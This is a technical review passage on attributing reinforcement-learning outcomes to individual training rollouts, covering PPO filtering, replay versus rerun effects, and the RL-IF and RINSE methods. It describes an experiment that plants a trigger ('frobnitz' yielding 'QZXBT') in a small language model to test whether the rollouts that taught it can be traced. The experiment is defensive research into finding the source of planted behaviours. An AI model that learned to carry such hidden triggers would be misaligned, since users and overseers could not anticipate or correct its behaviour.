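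The performance target uses the same advantage estimates as training, some of which are wrong. Hu and colleagues argue that the errors mostly average out while PPO is improving the policy. In one round of a driving game, ordinary training made the policy worse, and removing the records with negative scores lowered performance further.

On FrozenLake, a small grid game, the most harmful records had advantage estimates that were far from the true values and often had the wrong sign. Different records were also influential at different stages of training. When a simulated driver was learning to slow down behind another car, the top records early on rewarded slowing down or penalised other actions, whatever the traffic. Later, the top records came from situations like this one. Near convergence, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise.

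Hu and colleagues then filtered out harmful records before each round's updates. To save time, they calculated each score only once, using the parameters from the start of the round. Across six environments, filtering reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67%. Removing a similar number of records at random did worse than ordinary training, so the choice of records mattered. But the researchers tried several filtering strengths and reported the best for each environment. On LunarLander, a landing game, the average reduction was 28% when they dropped an eighth of the negative records and only 9% when they dropped them all.

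They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Filtering removed about half of the responses, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. Training also needed about half as many rounds, so it was roughly four times as fast overall. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) later applied similar filtering to language models.

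These experiments show that the scores are useful for filtering but don't test whether a record's score matches the effect of removing it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't be clearly interpreted in terms of an alternative training run.

### Looking for the rollouts that taught a behaviour

Finding the rollouts from which a model learned an unwanted behaviour may be harder than filtering out records that do more harm than good. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this kind of tracing with BehaviorTrace, a set of evaluation tools that plants a behaviour with a known cause.

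The behaviour was to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with the invented word "QZXBT". Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, first learned the association from ten examples in 200 steps of supervised training. It then trained for 1,000 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses, or rollouts, to each prompt (four here) and compares each one's reward with the group's average. During the first 200 GRPO steps, about half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". The task was to identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

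An earlier, similar experiment, in which the bonus applied throughout training, provides evidence that these rollouts caused the behaviour. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts did not change this share.

In the main experiment, Nautiyal ranked all the rollouts and measured precision. With 1,000 boosted rollouts, for example, precision would be the share of the top 1,000 that had received the bonus. The table gives the range over three seeds.

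| Ranking | All steps | Early steps with a nonzero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 0.38–0.42 | 0.45–0.47 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.39–0.41 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.39–0.42 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Random order | 0.08–0.10 | 0.44–0.48 |
| Best possible with one score per step | 0.55–0.58 | 0.55–0.58 |

Over the whole run, the attribution methods did more than four times as well as chance, but so did gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour. This happened because, in GRPO, a group of responses contributes nothing to the update if they all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so it produced larger gradients in the steps where it applied. Among the early steps that changed the model, no method did clearly better than random order.

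The scores therefore identified which steps had trained the behaviour but not which rollouts showed it. This is partly because all 16 rollouts in a step shared one gradient and therefore one score. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have beaten chance by only about 0.11 in the early window.

The study also includes a baseline named after Hu and colleagues' local buffer, which had a precision of zero over the whole run. The baseline selects rollouts from late in training, while the bonus applied only early. The result is not evidence against Hu and colleagues' framework, which would explain an early checkpoint by the buffer that had just trained it.

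To separate the rollouts within a step, Nautiyal calculated a gradient for each response. The training logs kept only hashes, which can't be turned back into text, so this test used new responses generated from the step-100 checkpoint. The test measured how often a response containing "QZXBT" ranked above one without it from the same group, where chance is 0.5.

By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual and the model gave it a low probability. Ranking responses by their average token probability alone scored between 0.72 and 0.80, at least as well as any gradient method on the same responses. After adjusting for this, the results varied with the seed:

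| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53 with another set of responses from the same seed-1 checkpoint, so a single run could support either conclusion.

A more basic limitation of this test is that the model never trained on the new responses. The test therefore shows whether gradients can be used to identify a response that contains the behaviour, not one that taught it. Saving the original responses, or the random seeds needed to regenerate them, would allow a direct test.

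Across seeds, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone consistently pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from real responses, with cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When Nautiyal instead built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, where it didn't normally occur, the cosines were close to zero or negative. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, in which the few relevant tokens contribute little to the gradient.

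The study covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. A text search for "QZXBT" would find nearly all the boosted rollouts, so the experiment can't show how attribution would perform on a behaviour such as flattery, which has no fixed wording.

### Replaying a run and rerunning the learner

To measure influence past the end of the round, we have to decide what happens to the data collected later. Rege distinguishes two options. Replay trains the altered learner on the later data that the original learner collected, as MAGIC does when it rebuilds a recorded run. Conditional intervention keeps the history up to and including the removed item, but the altered learner doesn't update on that item and collects its own data from then on.

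Let F be the outcome of interest, such as the final policy's expected reward. The two effects are

replay effect = F(altered learner, recorded data) − F(original learner, recorded data)

rerun effect = average of F(altered learner, its own data) − average of F(original learner, its own data)

The second formula needs averages because collecting data is random.

A two-round example shows that the effects can have opposite signs. In each round, a learner chooses between two slot machines, called arms 1 and 0, and chooses arm 1 with probability p. Both arms always give a reward of 1. After choosing arm 1, the learner adds η/p to the log-odds of arm 1, log(p/(1 − p)). After choosing arm 0, it subtracts η/(1 − p). The less likely a choice was, the larger the update.

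The learner starts with p = 0.25 and chooses arm 1 in round 1. With η = 0.275, the update raises p to 0.5. Round 2 uses η = 2. If we remove the first update, p is still 0.25 when round 2 begins.

| | With the first update | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing arm 1 in round 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Final p if round 2 chooses arm 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Final p if round 2 chooses arm 0 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
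| Average final p | 0.500 | 0.267 |

Replay keeps the choice in round 2 fixed, so it compares the two columns within the second or third row. In both rows, removing the first update raises the final p, by 0.011 on average. But a learner without that update is also less likely to choose arm 1 in round 2. When the learner makes its own choice, removing the update lowers the average final p by 0.233.

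The difference comes from the change in the data:

rerun effect = average replay effect + effect of the changed data

−0.233 = 0.011 − 0.244

Rege proves the corresponding formula for a small change in an item's weight and uses this kind of two-armed problem to prove that the signs can differ. The paper's informal explanation describes a learner that gets no reward from a poor arm and so switches to the better one. That can't happen in this model, because a reward of zero causes no update, but the proof uses a reward of 1 and doesn't depend on the explanation.

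### When recorded data are enough

When the later data don't depend on the learner, as in ordinary training on a fixed dataset, the rerun effect equals the average replay effect.

When the data depend on the learner, even a complete set of replays may not be enough to determine an update's effect. In another of Rege's examples, the learner's state θ is 0 after the first update and −1 without it. The environment then produces the outcome we measure, which is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)) and 0 otherwise. The original learner gets a 1 half the time, whatever the value of γ. Replay keeps the outcome fixed, so the effect it measures is always zero. In a rerun without the first update, the chance of a 1 is 12% if γ = 2 and 88% if γ = −2. Records from the original learner follow the same distribution in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether removing the update would raise or lower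 the chance of a 1.

Recorded data can be enough if the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and we know the probabilities of those choices. We can then weight each recorded future by its probability under the altered learner divided by its probability under the original one. In the example with two arms, futures where the learner chooses arm 1 get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and those where it chooses arm 0 get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. With these weights, the average final p without the first update is 0.267, which matches the rerun.

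A language model that answers prompts from a fixed list, with a fixed program scoring the answers, meets this condition. The method also requires the original learner to have some chance of producing every future that the altered one could produce. It averages over many possible futures, but a training run records only one. Over many rounds, the importance weights become products of many ratios and can vary enormously, so a usable estimate may need far more data than anyone has.

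Replay can still be a good approximation when updates are small. For the two-armed problem, Rege proves that if the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between the two effects is at most proportional to η². With a constant learning rate, this bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so halving the learning rate doesn't reduce the bound if training then takes twice as many rounds.

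Between these extremes, one can let the removal affect data collection for L rounds and then return to the original learner's way of collecting data. Setting L to zero gives the average replay effect, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives the full rerun effect. The altered learner keeps updating throughout, so L limits only how long the removal can affect data collection.

### How much the changed data matter in practice

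Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended SGD-influence to cover both effects. Within a later round, let Δ_0 be the gap between the altered and original parameters when the policy collects its rollouts. Each update carries the current gap forward with the usual transition matrix and adds

−(η/|B|) × (sum over records x in the batch of (∇log π(x) · Δ_0) g(x))

The dot product estimates how much the gap changes the probability of collecting record x, where g(x) is that record's gradient. Leaving out this term gives a replay estimate. A single backward pass can still score every record.

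To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed groups of 4,096 records from two rounds of training on simulated robots and let the retrained policies collect new data. They retrained 32 times for each group and used 256 retraining runs for single records on FrozenLake. The table gives the correlations between the estimated and actual effects.

| Task | Both effects | Replay only | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
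| Ant, a four-legged robot | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.055 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.138 |
| FrozenLake | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

For the robots, accounting for changed data made almost no difference. It seemed to help on FrozenLake, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the other two methods had standard errors of about 0.16. The learning rate was 50 times higher on FrozenLake than for the robots, which fits the theory that changed data matters more when updates are larger. But FrozenLake used SGD and the robots used Adam, so the rates aren't directly comparable. All three tests covered only two rounds, so changes in the data had little time to build up.

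The number of rounds matters even if the later data stay fixed. In a replay test, TracIn matched retraining well over one round but not over longer periods of up to five rounds, while RL-IF's accuracy fell slowly. On LunarLander, some records looked harmful over a short period but improved the policy in the long run. One-round scores are therefore better for explaining the next checkpoint than for judging a record's lasting value.

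Liu and colleagues' filtering method, RINSE, trains for a window of up to five rounds, scores every record by its estimated effect on the policy at the end of the window, then returns to the start and retrains without the most harmful records. Across six environments, it needed about 43% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. It also needed fewer rollouts than Hu and colleagues' one-round filter in every environment. But RINSE trains on each window twice, and in two of the six environments it took longer than ordinary PPO.

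RINSE uses the replay estimate and retrains on the recorded rollouts, so it never collects the data that the improved policy would have produced within the window. On the two robot tasks where Liu and colleagues varied the window's length, the benefit levelled off at about five rounds. They expect very long windows to work poorly because the recorded rollouts no longer match the retrained policy's behaviour.
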